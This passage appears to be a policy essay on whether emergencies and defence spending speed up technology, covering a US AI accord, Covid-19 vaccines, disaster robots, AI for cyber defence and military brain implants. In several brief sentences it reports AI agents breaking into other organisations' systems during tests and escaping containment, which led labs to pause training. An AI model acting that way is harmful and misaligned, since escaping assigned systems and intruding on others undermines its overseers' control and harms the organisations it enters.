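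Clayton has talked about both speed and restraint. In October he said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that companies were responsible if their products hacked a website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to keep the government informed while "not holding people back". On 5 November the Justice Department started its own task force to work with him. It is meant to stop criminals and foreign states from compromising or misusing American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

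The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. By then, it is also to announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board aims to meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

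These steps encourage restraint slightly. An auditor and a board committee will take up some of the managers' time, and a good auditor might persuade a company to delay a risky training run. But nothing due by the deadlines would limit compute, let the government stop a run, or give the companies extra chips, land or money. Democrats in Congress have complained that a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules.

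The recommendations due in February could matter more. A duty to report incidents would require a few staff at a large company. Requiring a licence for every large training run could add months, depending on how fast officials worked, but it would go against the June order and Trump's repeated promises not to stifle AI.

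## Do disasters and emergencies speed technology up?

During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies had an authorised vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. If an emergency could speed up AI as much, it would save far more time than the few days that the Pentagon's data-centre request might save. But the vaccine makers started with a method that was almost ready, and emergency services mostly buy existing technology.

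### How the vaccines came so fast

The US health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. By the end of that year they had committed about $13 billion to Covid-19 vaccines, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

A company normally tests a vaccine on animals, then on fewer than 100 people, then on a few hundred, then often on thousands, before it starts mass production. This order saves money, because if the vaccine fails at one step, the company doesn't pay for the next. In 2020 companies combined or overlapped the trial phases, ran some animal studies alongside human trials, and began mass production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. But they all still checked safety in a small group before starting large trials.

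An invented example shows why companies don't usually build production lines before trial results arrive. Suppose a line costs $1 billion and takes six months to set up, and the vaccine has an even chance of working. A company that waits for the results loses nothing if the vaccine fails. A company that builds during the trial saves six months but has a 50% chance of losing $1 billion, an average loss of $500 million. Few companies would pay that much to start selling six months earlier. A government might if thousands of its citizens were dying every month. Warp Speed moved much of this risk to taxpayers.

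Officials also backed six vaccines based on three technologies. If each had a 40% chance of succeeding in time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 95%. The variety of technologies mattered too, because vaccines that use the same technology may fail for the same reason. Two of the six were ready by December 2020.

The Covid-19 pandemic itself shortened the vaccine trials, because researchers can tell whether a vaccine works only after enough volunteers have caught the disease. Pfizer's final analysis used 170 cases among more than 40,000 volunteers, and the virus was so common that the trial reached that number within four months. With a tenth as many infections, the same trial might have taken two years or more.

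Warp Speed probably did more to increase the supply of vaccines than to bring forward the first one. Human trials had started in March, two months before the programme began. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed the first authorised vaccine without American development money, although the US government ordered 100 million doses in advance. Moderna depended much more on public money. BARDA, the US agency that develops medicines for health emergencies, paid about $1.7 billion towards Moderna's trials, as Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) found in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*.

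Even with this money, production grew slowly. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the programme's 300 million goal.

### The work that came before

Pfizer's and Moderna's Covid-19 vaccines drew on decades of earlier research. They use mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Researchers first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993. In 2005, after more than a decade of work, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found a way to stop the molecule from causing severe inflammation. Other researchers developed the fat particles that carry it into cells, and by 2016 scientists knew which shape of a coronavirus's spike protein a vaccine should imitate. When the Covid-19 virus appeared,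 scientists described its spike within weeks.

Lalani and colleagues traced $337 million of US government money that went directly into developing mRNA vaccines between 1985 and 2019. DARPA provided $72 million of it. The agency funded Moderna and the German company CureVac, which began the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, against rabies, in 2013. The largest share, $148 million, was BARDA's 2016 award to Moderna for a Zika vaccine, so an earlier emergency helped prepare for Covid-19.

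Private investors spent much more than DARPA. BioNTech raised $270 million in a single funding round in 2018 and lost about €180 million in 2019, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*. But DARPA's money may have been more useful than its size suggests, because it came when the companies were young and few people would pay to protect soldiers from rare diseases.

*The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* goes too far in stating that mRNA vaccine technology did not exist before the pandemic. No company had a product on sale, but several had tested mRNA vaccines in people.

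The Covid-19 pandemic probably brought mRNA vaccines into use several years early, although very little of the US government's spending on them went to new science. Without the pandemic, the first mRNA vaccine might not have been approved until the late 2020s. Of the $31.6 billion that the government spent on mRNA vaccines between January 2020 and March 2022, 92% bought doses, 7% paid for trials, and less than 1% went to manufacturing capacity and research. In May 2024, Moderna's vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection, became the first mRNA vaccine approved in the US for a disease other than Covid-19. It benefited from the factories and experience that Covid-19 spending had paid for.

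Emergency demand can also disappear. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

### Robots for the next Fukushima

After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear power station in March 2011, radiation kept people out of parts of it, and the available robots could do little more than observe from a distance (Bouchard (2026), *Physical AI*). DARPA responded with a contest for robots that could work in such places. Disaster relief was one of the Pentagon's ten primary missions at the time, according to slides by Gill Pratt, who ran the contest (Pratt (2014), *DARPA Robotics Challenge*).

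Twenty-three teams reached the finals in California in June 2015 and competed for $3.5 million, according to Pellerin (2015), in *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*. Each robot had an hour to do eight tasks, on its own power and with a poor radio link to its operators. Asia Research News lists the tasks:

- drive a vehicle
- get out of it
- open a door
- turn a valve
- make a hole in a wall
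- do a surprise task, such as turning on a switch
- cross rubble or debris
- climb stairs

Three teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST, a South Korean university, won in 44 minutes 28 seconds, ahead of the Florida institute IHMC and Carnegie Mellon University. The robots made few decisions of their own. The Guardian reported that Gill Pratt called them "mostly puppets with a little bit of smarts in them".

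Jerry Pratt, who led IHMC's walking-robot research, predicted that the contest would bring the decade of the humanoid robot "maybe one decade sooner". The robots' later history gives his prediction only limited support.

Rainbow, a company founded by KAIST researchers, built the winning robot, and Samsung has since become its largest shareholder. IHMC competed with an Atlas, a robot that Boston Dynamics had developed with DARPA's money. DARPA was Boston Dynamics' first customer and supported the company for about two decades. Google bought it in 2013, and Hyundai acquired it in 2021 in a deal that valued it at about $1.1 billion, then absorbed more than 1.2 trillion won (roughly $0.9 billion) in losses over four years, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Atlas shows how deep tech survives* (2026). Hyundai plans to be able to make 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028, The Korea Herald's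 *How Hyundai's humanoid robots stole the spotlight at CES* reports. Atlas's balance and whole-body control came partly from defence research, but Hyundai is paying to turn the robot into a product.

People from DARPA's contests took some of their knowledge to companies that make humanoid robots. The chief executive of Apptronik, an American robot maker, told OODA Loop that many humanoid companies have staff with roots in the contests. Jerry Pratt later became chief technology officer of Figure, one such company.

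Most humanoids sold today have no direct link to DARPA's robotics contest. Chinese companies make about 97% of them, helped by cheap parts and heavy state support (Stanciuc, 2026, *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*), and no team from mainland China was in the contest's 2015 finals. Manufacturers shipped 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than 70% of them to industrial and commercial buyers, according to a market-research estimate in Hindustan Times' *What the robots are telling us*. In July Samsung committed about $14 billion to robotics, while DARPA's contest cost tens of millions. Gill Pratt now attributes the recent progress of humanoids to better AI (TRI's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*), which came mostly from commercial research.

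The contest probably saved the American and South Korean companies a year or two rather than ten. If it had saved ten years, humanoids without it would not reach their 2026 level until 2036. That is hard to believe, because the AI, the cheap parts and most of the money came from elsewhere.

Disaster robots have progressed more slowly than factory robots. In November 2024, engineers at Fukushima used a remote-controlled device to remove the first 0.7 grams of an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris. A Beijing contest in October 2026 gave 29 teams 14 tasks in simulated disasters, and some robots operated without human control. However, Libero's *Robot tra macerie e missioni impossibili* reports that motors still overheat and batteries run down too quickly.

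Armed forces still want more than engineers can deliver. IHMC was among the five winners of a US Army humanoid contest in September 2026, yet its robot failed to tip soil into a bucket and later collapsed. The Army wanted a robot that could run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and operate for 24 hours. One of IHMC's engineers told Military Times that no existing robot could do this (*US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, 2026). Each of the ten finalists received $25,000, which would pay for perhaps a few weeks of a small team's work.

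### What emergency services buy

Emergency services already use AI for several jobs, most of which need only small, specialised models. In California, software checks images from more than 1,000 cameras and alerts firefighters when it detects smoke. According to the state's fire service, the software found 77 fires before anyone called the emergency number during a two-month trial in 2023. It has to distinguish smoke from fog and dust, an ability that helps firefighters but does little to make AI more general.

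In 2019 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit ran a contest for software that compares satellite pictures from before and after a disaster and marks the damaged buildings. It released a training set covering about 850,000 buildings, and rescuers used software from the contest after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey.

AI could also help the people who answer emergency calls. Researchers in Copenhagen trained a model to recognise cardiac arrest from a caller's words. On old recordings, it recognised 84% of cases, while the dispatchers had recognised 73%. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the model's alerts recognised 93.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who didn't, a difference that could have been due to chance. The ambulance service's next problem was how dispatchers use the alerts, and a larger model would not necessarily solve it.

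US emergency-response budgets leave little room for general AI research. Congress provided about $22.5 billion in 2025 for the Disaster Relief Fund run by FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, and the Trump administration requested about $26.5 billion for 2026. The fund pays for things like temporary housing, clearing debris and rebuilding roads. FEMA's two main grant programmes for fire departments provide about $650 million a year for firefighters' wages, vehicles and protective equipment.

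FEMA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, has a research arm with a budget of about $0.7 billion a year, under 1% of the department's total. Most of the research money goes to work such as detecting explosives and biological threats. If all of it were spent on extra computing power for AI, the formula used for the Pentagon's money gives a gain of about five hours. If a tenth were, still a generous assumption, the gain would be half an hour.

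### Buying protection from AI agents

Cyber defence is different because its customers want the most capable models. On 22 June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses was months away, according to Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. In July the public learned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had already broken into other organisations during tests.

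So far, defenders have mostly received access to existing models, often at the laboratories' expense. In April, before those break-ins became public, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in cash for open-source security groups, according to Mint's *Futile to resist?*. In late August, more than 100 organisations, including the leading laboratories, called for better access, funding and training for defenders. OpenAI pledged $1 billion in September to make its defensive tools and training easier to get. Credits use chips that could have trained a new model, and they bring in no revenue now, though they may later if the users become customers.

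Governments pay for some access to AI models, but probably not enough to change what laboratories can develop. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a month. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that would cost $1.5 million a month, or $18 million a year. This is less than 0.03% of OpenAI's reported annualised revenue of nearly $70 billion. At five times the price, it would be slightly more than 0.1%.

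According to OpenAI, which has an interest in saying so, the EU's cyber agency used the models to find four weaknesses in software that EU institutions use, and Polish specialists used them to find six in the software of a common brand of router. The manufacturers fixed all ten. These findings are good reasons for governments to buy more access, but the models had this capability before governments bought access to them.

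The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* describes President Trump's June order, which created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate repairs to software weaknesses and encourages the use of defensive AI in rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These measures again mostly spread existing tools.

Some emergency spending could produce new capabilities. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) urge the EU to invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. If European governments paid for their own model, more laboratories would be working on advanced AI, though a new one would probably spend its first years catching up. Cyber defence also provides good training problems, because a computer can check whether an attack still works after a repair. Training on these problems might make models better at programming generally, but laboratories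 already have strong commercial reasons to improve that skill.

Much of the emergency money may not go to AI. The experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think established security measures can largely control the threat from AI hacking. A hospital that follows their advice might replace its old computers before it pays for a frontier model.

### Would an emergency do the same for transformative AI?

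An emergency shortens development most when people know exactly what they need, have a method that nearly works, can count on a buyer, and can safely shorten the regulatory process. The entries in the table are judgements.

| Technology | Known target | Nearly ready method | Guaranteed buyer | Rules that can safely be compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
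| Disaster robots, 2015 | Yes | No | No | Rules were not the obstacle |
| AI for cyber defence, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Some purchasing rules |
| Transformative AI | Only loosely | Disputed | Already has many buyers | Few in the US |

A vaccine contract can specify a virus and a minimum level of protection, but there is no equally clear specification for AI that would transform the economy. A government could pay for something narrower, such as a system that completes month-long software projects, but developers might then produce a system that passes the test and is much less useful for other work. In emergencies, governments also usually want something specific. Officials facing a new disease would ask for AI that designs drugs, which might help medicine a lot without bringing general AI closer.

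The search for an HIV vaccine shows most clearly why a ready method matters. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and charities badly wanted one, and Lalani and colleagues cite a figure of $15 billion for HIV vaccine research. There is still no vaccine, because the virus changes too quickly and evades the immune system too well for the methods researchers have tried. If today's AI methods need only more computing power, transformative AI is like a Covid-19 vaccine that only needs factories, and emergency money could help to the extent that chips are available. If they lack an essential idea, it is more like an HIV vaccine, which money and strong demand have not yet produced. AI researchers disagree about which is the case.

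A guaranteed buyer matters when a company fears that demand will vanish. Vaccine makers saw this happen with SARS, which died out in 2003–04 before they could finish a vaccine. The leading AI laboratories already have more customers than their chips can serve, so a government's promise to buy would matter mainly if demand fell.

AI also has fewer regulatory delays to shorten than vaccines did. An American laboratory needs no government licence to train a model, so officials could do little to speed up the work beyond hurrying permits for power stations and data centres. The other delays are mostly the laboratories' own safety tests. Cutting those would go further than the vaccine makers did, because they overlapped their trials but still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of people before selling them. A laboratory that skipped its containment test would not know whether its agents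 stay inside their assigned systems. When agents did escape in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, so an emergency caused by AI may well slow development down.

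## Could military demand bring forward human augmentation?

Military funding has probably brought brain implants for paralysed patients forward by a few years. So far, it has produced little for healthy people beyond ways of staying awake. Human augmentation is a much smaller field than AI, so a defence ministry can increase the field's total budget by a larger proportion, but more of the remaining work has to happen one step at a time.

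### Three forecasts

In December 2001, the US National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department held a workshop on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, describes benefits that participants expected within ten to twenty years, or by about 2022 at the latest. It includes seven goals for national security. The assessments in the table are judgements.

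| Goal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linked sensors and data that give warning of threats | Largely met |
| Uncrewed combat vehicles | Met in the air, partly at sea, hardly on land |
| Training in virtual reality | Met |
| Detection of and protection against chemical, biological, radiological and explosive weapons | Partly met |
| Lighter and better-informed equipment for soldiers | Better-informed, but still heavy |
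| Drug-free treatments for sleep loss, poor alertness and injury | Not met for sleep loss or alertness |
| Control of machines through a brain interface that also sends sensations back | Only for patients in trials |

Most of the goals that needed better machines have been at least partly met, but the goals that needed changes to the body have not. The most ambitious goal was the brain interface, which the participants hoped would let a machine respond to a soldier's brain signals before the thought behind them was fully formed.

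*Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Pentagon, judged four technologies feasible by 2050: enhanced eyes, enhanced hearing, muscles controlled by light from implanted threads, and brain implants that send data both ways. It also predicted that by 2030 special forces, pilots, drone operators and intelligence staff would be using brain implants, and an implant laid over the tissue of the eye might let people see infrared.

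The brain-implant forecast will almost certainly fail. As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that any healthy service member has such an implant, and it is very unlikely that even ten will be using one in their ordinary work by the end of 2030. The eye forecast has done a little better. In a trial published in 2025, a chip under the retina let most of the elderly patients who completed a year read letters they could not read before. But their sight remained far below normal, and nobody is offering the chip to people who see well.

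Emanuel and colleagues assumed that the science would work and did not examine how engineers would develop the technology, so their dates are weak evidence about timing.

One paper ranked nine abilities by how much an improvement in each would matter on the battlefield. Situational awareness came first, followed by strength and speed. Attention and memory came seventh, learning eighth and the sense of smell last. A ministry that followed this ranking would spend little on memory and learning, the abilities most likely to transform an economy.

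Emanuel and colleagues also predicted that civilian demand would largely drive these technologies, with healthcare as the main market. They thought defence would probably not drive the market "in its later stages", so it could still matter early on. For brain implants in particular, they expected that soldiers' needs would influence the advances and that companies would sustain the products.

The British and German planners who wrote the UK Ministry of Defence study in 2021 used a stricter test, counting a technology as having arrived only when it worked fully, its associated problems had been dealt with, and it had proved usable in the field. They named poor understanding of the human body as the main bottleneck and thought public acceptance would set the pace. Buying equipment does little to improve either. They also thought armed forces could gain a lot at low cost, and without implants,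 by monitoring people's sleep, food and training more closely.

### What the military programmes produced

DARPA has paid for most of the best-known American augmentation research. US Special Operations Command ran the powered-suit programme.

| Programme | Aim | Known funding | Result | Did it reach healthy users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionizing Prosthetics, from 2006 | Arms that work almost like natural ones | More than $100 million | One approved arm and one research arm | No |
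| SUBNETS, from 2013 | Implants for depression and other psychiatric illness | About $70 million planned | Experiments in patients | No |
| RAM, from 2013 | Implants that restore memory | Up to $40 million | Better recall in short experiments | No |
| TALOS, 2013–19 | An armoured, powered suit for commandos | Reportedly about $80 million | Cancelled; some parts continued separately | Only in tests |
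| N3, from 2018 | A brain interface without surgery | About $37 million for two of six teams | Laboratory and animal research | No product |
| Stimulants and caffeine products | Alertness despite sleep loss | No single budget | Several usable products | Yes |

Revolutionizing Prosthetics came closest to an ordinary medical success. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an arm from the company DEKA in 2014, after a study with 36 users. About 90% of them could do things with it that they couldn't do with their existing prosthesis. Two veterans received the first commercial arms in 2017. The more advanced arm, from Johns Hopkins University, remained mainly a research tool.

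Jan Scheuermann, a paralysed woman, used electrodes in her brain to move the Johns Hopkins arm and later to fly a simulated F-35 fighter. The British and German planners expect this sort of progress from rehabilitation to military use, but this was a demonstration with one patient. A healthy pilot can already control an aircraft by hand, so an implant would have to work better than manual control to be worth an operation.

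The memory experiments come closer to transformative augmentation. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. Software learned to recognise when a patient was unlikely to remember a word, and stimulated the brain at those moments. The patients then recalled about 15% more words, so someone who would have remembered 40 out of 100 would remember 46.

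Another team, at Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California, recorded the pattern of activity in a patient's hippocampus during successful memories, then stimulated the hippocampus with a similar pattern. The team reported that memory improved by about 35%. Both results suggest that stimulation can help memory. However, the experiments were small and short, and the patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, so healthy people might gain less. Remembering more words also doesn't necessarily mean learning a profession faster.

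As part of the mood research, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, found a way to estimate patients' moods from electrical activity in the brain. In 2021, a group there reported that a device had relieved one woman's severe depression by stimulating her brain whenever it detected her depressive brain pattern. The treatment is promising, but it wasn't designed to make healthy people more capable.

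DARPA's N3 programme deserves more attention from forecasters because it was meant for healthy service members from the start. DARPA wanted a device that could read from and write to 16 separate places within a tiny volume of brain, within 50 milliseconds and without surgery. The teams tried light, ultrasound, magnetic fields and injected nanoparticles. The skull blurs signals badly, and none of the teams has announced a device that soldiers can use. This suggests that money is not the main obstacle to healthy people using brain interfaces.

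TALOS failed for more mechanical reasons. Special Operations Command wanted a suit that combined armour, powered limbs, sensors and a display. It hoped for a prototype in 2018, but in 2019 an official said the suit was unsuitable for close combat. Emanuel and colleagues observed that existing powered suits often get in the way and make the wearer use more energy. The British and German planners thought such suits were better for carrying heavy loads in industry and military logistics.

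Stimulants have reached far more healthy people than any of these devices. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* mentions that armies have long used amphetamines in battle. The US Air Force later allowed some aircrew to take modafinil, which a French company had developed and American regulators approved in 1998 for narcolepsy. The civilian market therefore supplied the drug, and the armed forces found another use for it.

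US Army researchers helped develop a caffeine gum that works faster than a pill. They also found no clear advantage of modafinil over a large dose of caffeine in people who had been awake for about two days. DARPA's search for something better led to the drug CX717, which helped sleep-deprived monkeys but not people working simulated night shifts.

Stimulants mostly bring a tired person closer to normal. The UK Ministry of Defence study says they act on simple functions such as alertness and memory, not on high-level intelligence. Getting stimulants to squadrons faster would therefore do almost nothing to bring transformative augmentation forward.

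### Brain implants in 2026

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a machine, and sometimes sends signals back. A review of clinical trials found that 67 people had received implanted versions by the end of 2023. The American company Neuralink had enrolled 21 more by January 2026, and a Chinese trial of an implant called NEO has added about 30. This brings the worldwide total to well over 100, nearly all of them people with paralysis or another serious illness.

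The implants can restore a lot to such patients, but so far they offer healthy people very little. Neuralink's first user controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, while an able-bodied person with a mouse manages around 10. In a 2023 Stanford experiment, a woman who could no longer speak clearly produced 62 words a minute through her implant, with about one word in four wrong. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, later reached about 97% accuracy at roughly half that speed. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

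Companies may soon make brain-computer interfaces that work as well as a mouse or voice control. That wouldn't solve the harder problem of putting useful knowledge into the brain or improving how it reasons, because engineers can read a person's intention to move a cursor without understanding how the brain stores a theorem.

Regulators have begun to approve some of these devices for patients. In April 2025, the FDA cleared Precision Neuroscience's thin film of electrodes for up to 30 days of use. In March 2026, Chinese regulators approved NEO, an implant that rests outside the brain's protective membrane, for people with certain spinal injuries. It detects an attempt to grip and drives a glove that closes the hand. No regulator has approved a brain implant to enhance a healthy person's abilities.

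Private investment in brain interfaces has grown quickly. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, Synchron raised $200 million in November, and Merge Labs, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised about $250 million in January 2026. Together they raised $1.1 billion within eight months. An extra $100 million from a defence ministry would be about 9% of that. In AI, the Pentagon's $29.5 billion data-centre request is 4% of what four companies planned to invest in 2026. A ministry can therefore increase brain-interface funding by a larger percentage with about a three-hundredth of the money, though the same percentage increase doesn't save the same amount of time in both fields.

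China is also treating the field as an industry. In 2025 seven Chinese government bodies published a plan for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and for two or three internationally influential companies by 2030. Most of the uses it describes are medical or industrial. The armed forces might benefit later, but the plan is not good evidence that soldiers' needs are driving the work.

### How much of this rests on defence research?

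Quite a lot of the American work on brain-computer interfaces has had military funding. In the 1970s DARPA supported some of the first experiments, at the University of California, Los Angeles. Researchers in San Francisco later used DARPA money to build a "sewing machine" for electrodes, and some of them helped to found Neuralink, which inserts its flexible threads with a machine descended from that one. Synchron received early military funding. In 2017 DARPA promised up to $18 million to Paradromics, which now has permission to test an implant for restoring speech.

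Other parts came from civilian research. The US National Institutes of Health funded much of the early work on the Utah array, a small grid of needles that researchers have used in most long-running human trials. A French team in Grenoble used two wireless implants to let a paralysed man walk in a powered suit, although the suit hung from the ceiling to keep him upright. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing developed NEO, which has no known link to DARPA.

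The best evidence that the military funded work that private investors would not have comes from the company Cyberkinetics. In 2004 it began a trial in which a paralysed man used a Utah array to move a cursor, but it could not raise enough money to continue and closed in 2009. DARPA was already funding the prosthetic arms and their brain control by then, and it paid for this work for about a decade before investors returned on a large scale in the late 2010s.

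Money from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Veterans Affairs also kept the university trials going in those years, and researchers would have benefited from cheaper electronics and better machine learning even without DARPA. It seems reasonable to estimate that DARPA's funding brought implants for paralysed patients forward by two to five years. The gain for healthy people is probably smaller, because DARPA's programmes have not produced the abilities they are waiting for.

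### What money cannot remove

A paralysed person may accept a risky operation for the chance to use a computer again, but a healthy person has much more to lose. When surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, roughly 1 or 2% of patients have bleeding that causes symptoms, and several per cent get infections. Implants on the brain's surface may be safer, but if one seriously harmed even 1% of users, giving it to 20 million workers would injure 200,000 of them.

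Healthy people accept some surgical risk, as the popularity of laser eye surgery and cosmetic surgery shows. They might accept an implant too if it were safe enough and the benefit large enough. Showing that an implant is safe enough takes many volunteers. If 3,000 people receive one and none suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true rate of that harm is below 0.1% (3 divided by the number of people). With 120 people and no cases, the rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

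More money can pay for larger trials, but a one-year trial can't reveal a fault that takes eight years to appear. Most of the threads in Neuralink's first patient pulled partly out of his brain within weeks. The company recovered much of the lost performance by changing its software, and was lucky that the problem appeared so soon. Slow scarring around an electrode might take far longer to notice. Emanuel and colleagues also pointed out that nobody knew whether a brain implant could be fully reversed, since the brain may adapt to it.

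A regulator has to weigh these risks against the benefit, and improvement in a healthy person is harder to measure than recovery in a sick one. The British and German planners give the example of an augmentation that makes a commander more intelligent but worse at dealing with other people. Such an augmentation would appear successful in a trial that measured only intelligence.

Military command makes free consent even harder to obtain. A corporal may find it difficult to refuse an operation that a colonel recommends, especially if refusing means losing a place in an elite unit. US law normally requires the Pentagon to get service members' informed consent before giving them an unapproved drug, though the president can waive the requirement. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the FDA let the Pentagon skip consent for a pill meant to protect against nerve gas, and about 250,000 troops took it. In 2004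 a federal judge stopped compulsory anthrax vaccination because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for that purpose. Compulsory vaccination later resumed, but the dispute had lasted years even though a vaccine is a much smaller imposition than brain surgery.

Someone also has to maintain a soldier's implant after they leave the military. The British and German planners expect augmentations to become obsolete even faster than computers, and replacing an old implant may require another operation.

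Surgeons are also scarce. The United States has roughly 4,000 neurosurgeons. If each of them put in five implants a day for 200 days a year, and did nothing else, they would need five years to reach 20 million people. Robots could help, but hospitals would have to buy them and train people to supervise them.

Genetic change in embryos takes longest. More than 40 countries prohibit it, according to the UK Ministry of Defence study. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, twin girls who will not turn 20 until 2038. A court later jailed him. He was trying to protect the twins from HIV by disabling a gene. Disabling the same gene has improved learning in mice, which led some people to speculate about the girls' intelligence, but nobody has shown any such effect in them.

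Parents can also choose among unedited embryos, and some American clinics already offer tests marketed as predicting intelligence. A 2019 study estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average with the genetic predictors then available. Predictors have improved since, but any benefit to the workforce would still have to wait until the children grew up. Gene therapy for adults would avoid that wait, but it would require a safe way to change very many brain cells, and intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect.

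### A timeline for one implant

Suppose a laboratory starts developing an implant in January 2027 to help healthy adults learn faster. The durations below are invented, but they illustrate how much a funder could change the timeline.

| Step | Usual length (years) | Serial time | Time that money could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the device and test it in animals | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Test its safety in a few patients | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
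| Run a large trial in patients | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Get a regulator's approval | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Watch patients for slow-developing harm | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Run a trial in healthy volunteers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Build factories and train surgeons | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 14.5 | 7.5 |

Without extra money, healthy people would get the implant in January 2049. If a defence ministry paid enough to do the shortenable work *k* times as fast, the total time in years would be:

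*T* = 14.5 + 7.5/*k*

Doubling the speed would cut the time to 18.25 years, so the implant would arrive in spring 2045. Even with unlimited money, it would not arrive until the middle of 2041.

The ministry could save more time by letting steps overlap, as vaccine makers did in 2020. If the trial in healthy volunteers began two years into the five years of monitoring for slow-developing harm, both would finish together, and the ordinary total would fall from 22 years to 19. But the volunteers would be taking a risk that doctors had not yet had time to measure.

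The calculation so far assumes that the first design works. Suppose instead that each design has a 50% chance of failing in the large patient trial, and that each failure forces the laboratory to start again after ten years. On average, one design would fail before another succeeded, raising the expected total from 22 years to 32. If a ministry paid for two independent designs at once, the chance of both failing would be 25%, and the expected delay from failures would drop from 10 years to 3.3.

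Funding two designs is a better use of defence money than hurrying a single one. But the ministry would need to support both for ten years, whereas DARPA's programmes usually last around four or five. Funding two would also help much less if both failed because nobody understood how the brain turns new information into skill.

More money would speed up embryo editing even less. If scientists somehow had a safe and useful edit ready in 2035, and the first children were born in 2036, those children would turn 20 in 2056. More money could shorten only the research before 2035. Researchers would also want to follow the first children for some time before many other parents used the method.

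### Neglected research or ordinary medicine?

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises the US Congress, argued in April 2025 that America could not leave biotechnology to the market. It asked Congress for at least $15 billion over five years, partly to draw in private investors who avoid long and uncertain projects. Its main fear was that China would take the lead. Most of its proposals concern manufacturing, data and biotechnology in general, so only a small part of the money would probably reach augmentation.

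UK Strategic Command (2021) similarly warned that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous for Britain than falling behind in cyber warfare. Emanuel and colleagues wanted a national effort because they thought Chinese research was outpacing uncoordinated American investment. But they acknowledged that nobody had verified the common belief that America's adversaries are more willing to enhance people. Their own group based this belief on anecdotes about individual scientists, such as He Jiankui, whom the Chinese authorities punished.

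The history of Cyberkinetics supports the planners on one point, that markets sometimes abandon early research that later becomes valuable and that a defence agency with patient managers can sustain it. A few tens of millions of dollars may make a large difference when a field has only a handful of laboratories.

Medical demand becomes more important once a device works. About 1,700 American service members lost limbs in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with around two million Americans who live with limb loss. Nearly 800,000 people in the United States have a stroke each year. More than a million people worldwide have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals for the hearing nerve. These patients give companies a reason to build factories, and their medical records show which problems appear after ten years.

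Armed forces have never bought brain implants on the scale that they bought chips in the 1960s. They have paid for prototypes and left hospitals and investors to turn them into products. A military order for 5,000 implants could still help a small company survive, but it would come late, because a ministry can't responsibly place the order until use in patients has shown that the implant is safe.

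The two accounts mostly describe different periods. Defence money probably mattered most for brain interfaces between about 2002 and 2016, when investors were scarce. If the private boom continues, extra defence money will do less for devices that companies already want to sell to patients. It could still do a lot for research with no obvious patients, such as how to improve learning in people with normal memory. Given current military priorities, however, defence ministries are unlikely to fund that research.

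### Would AI do more?

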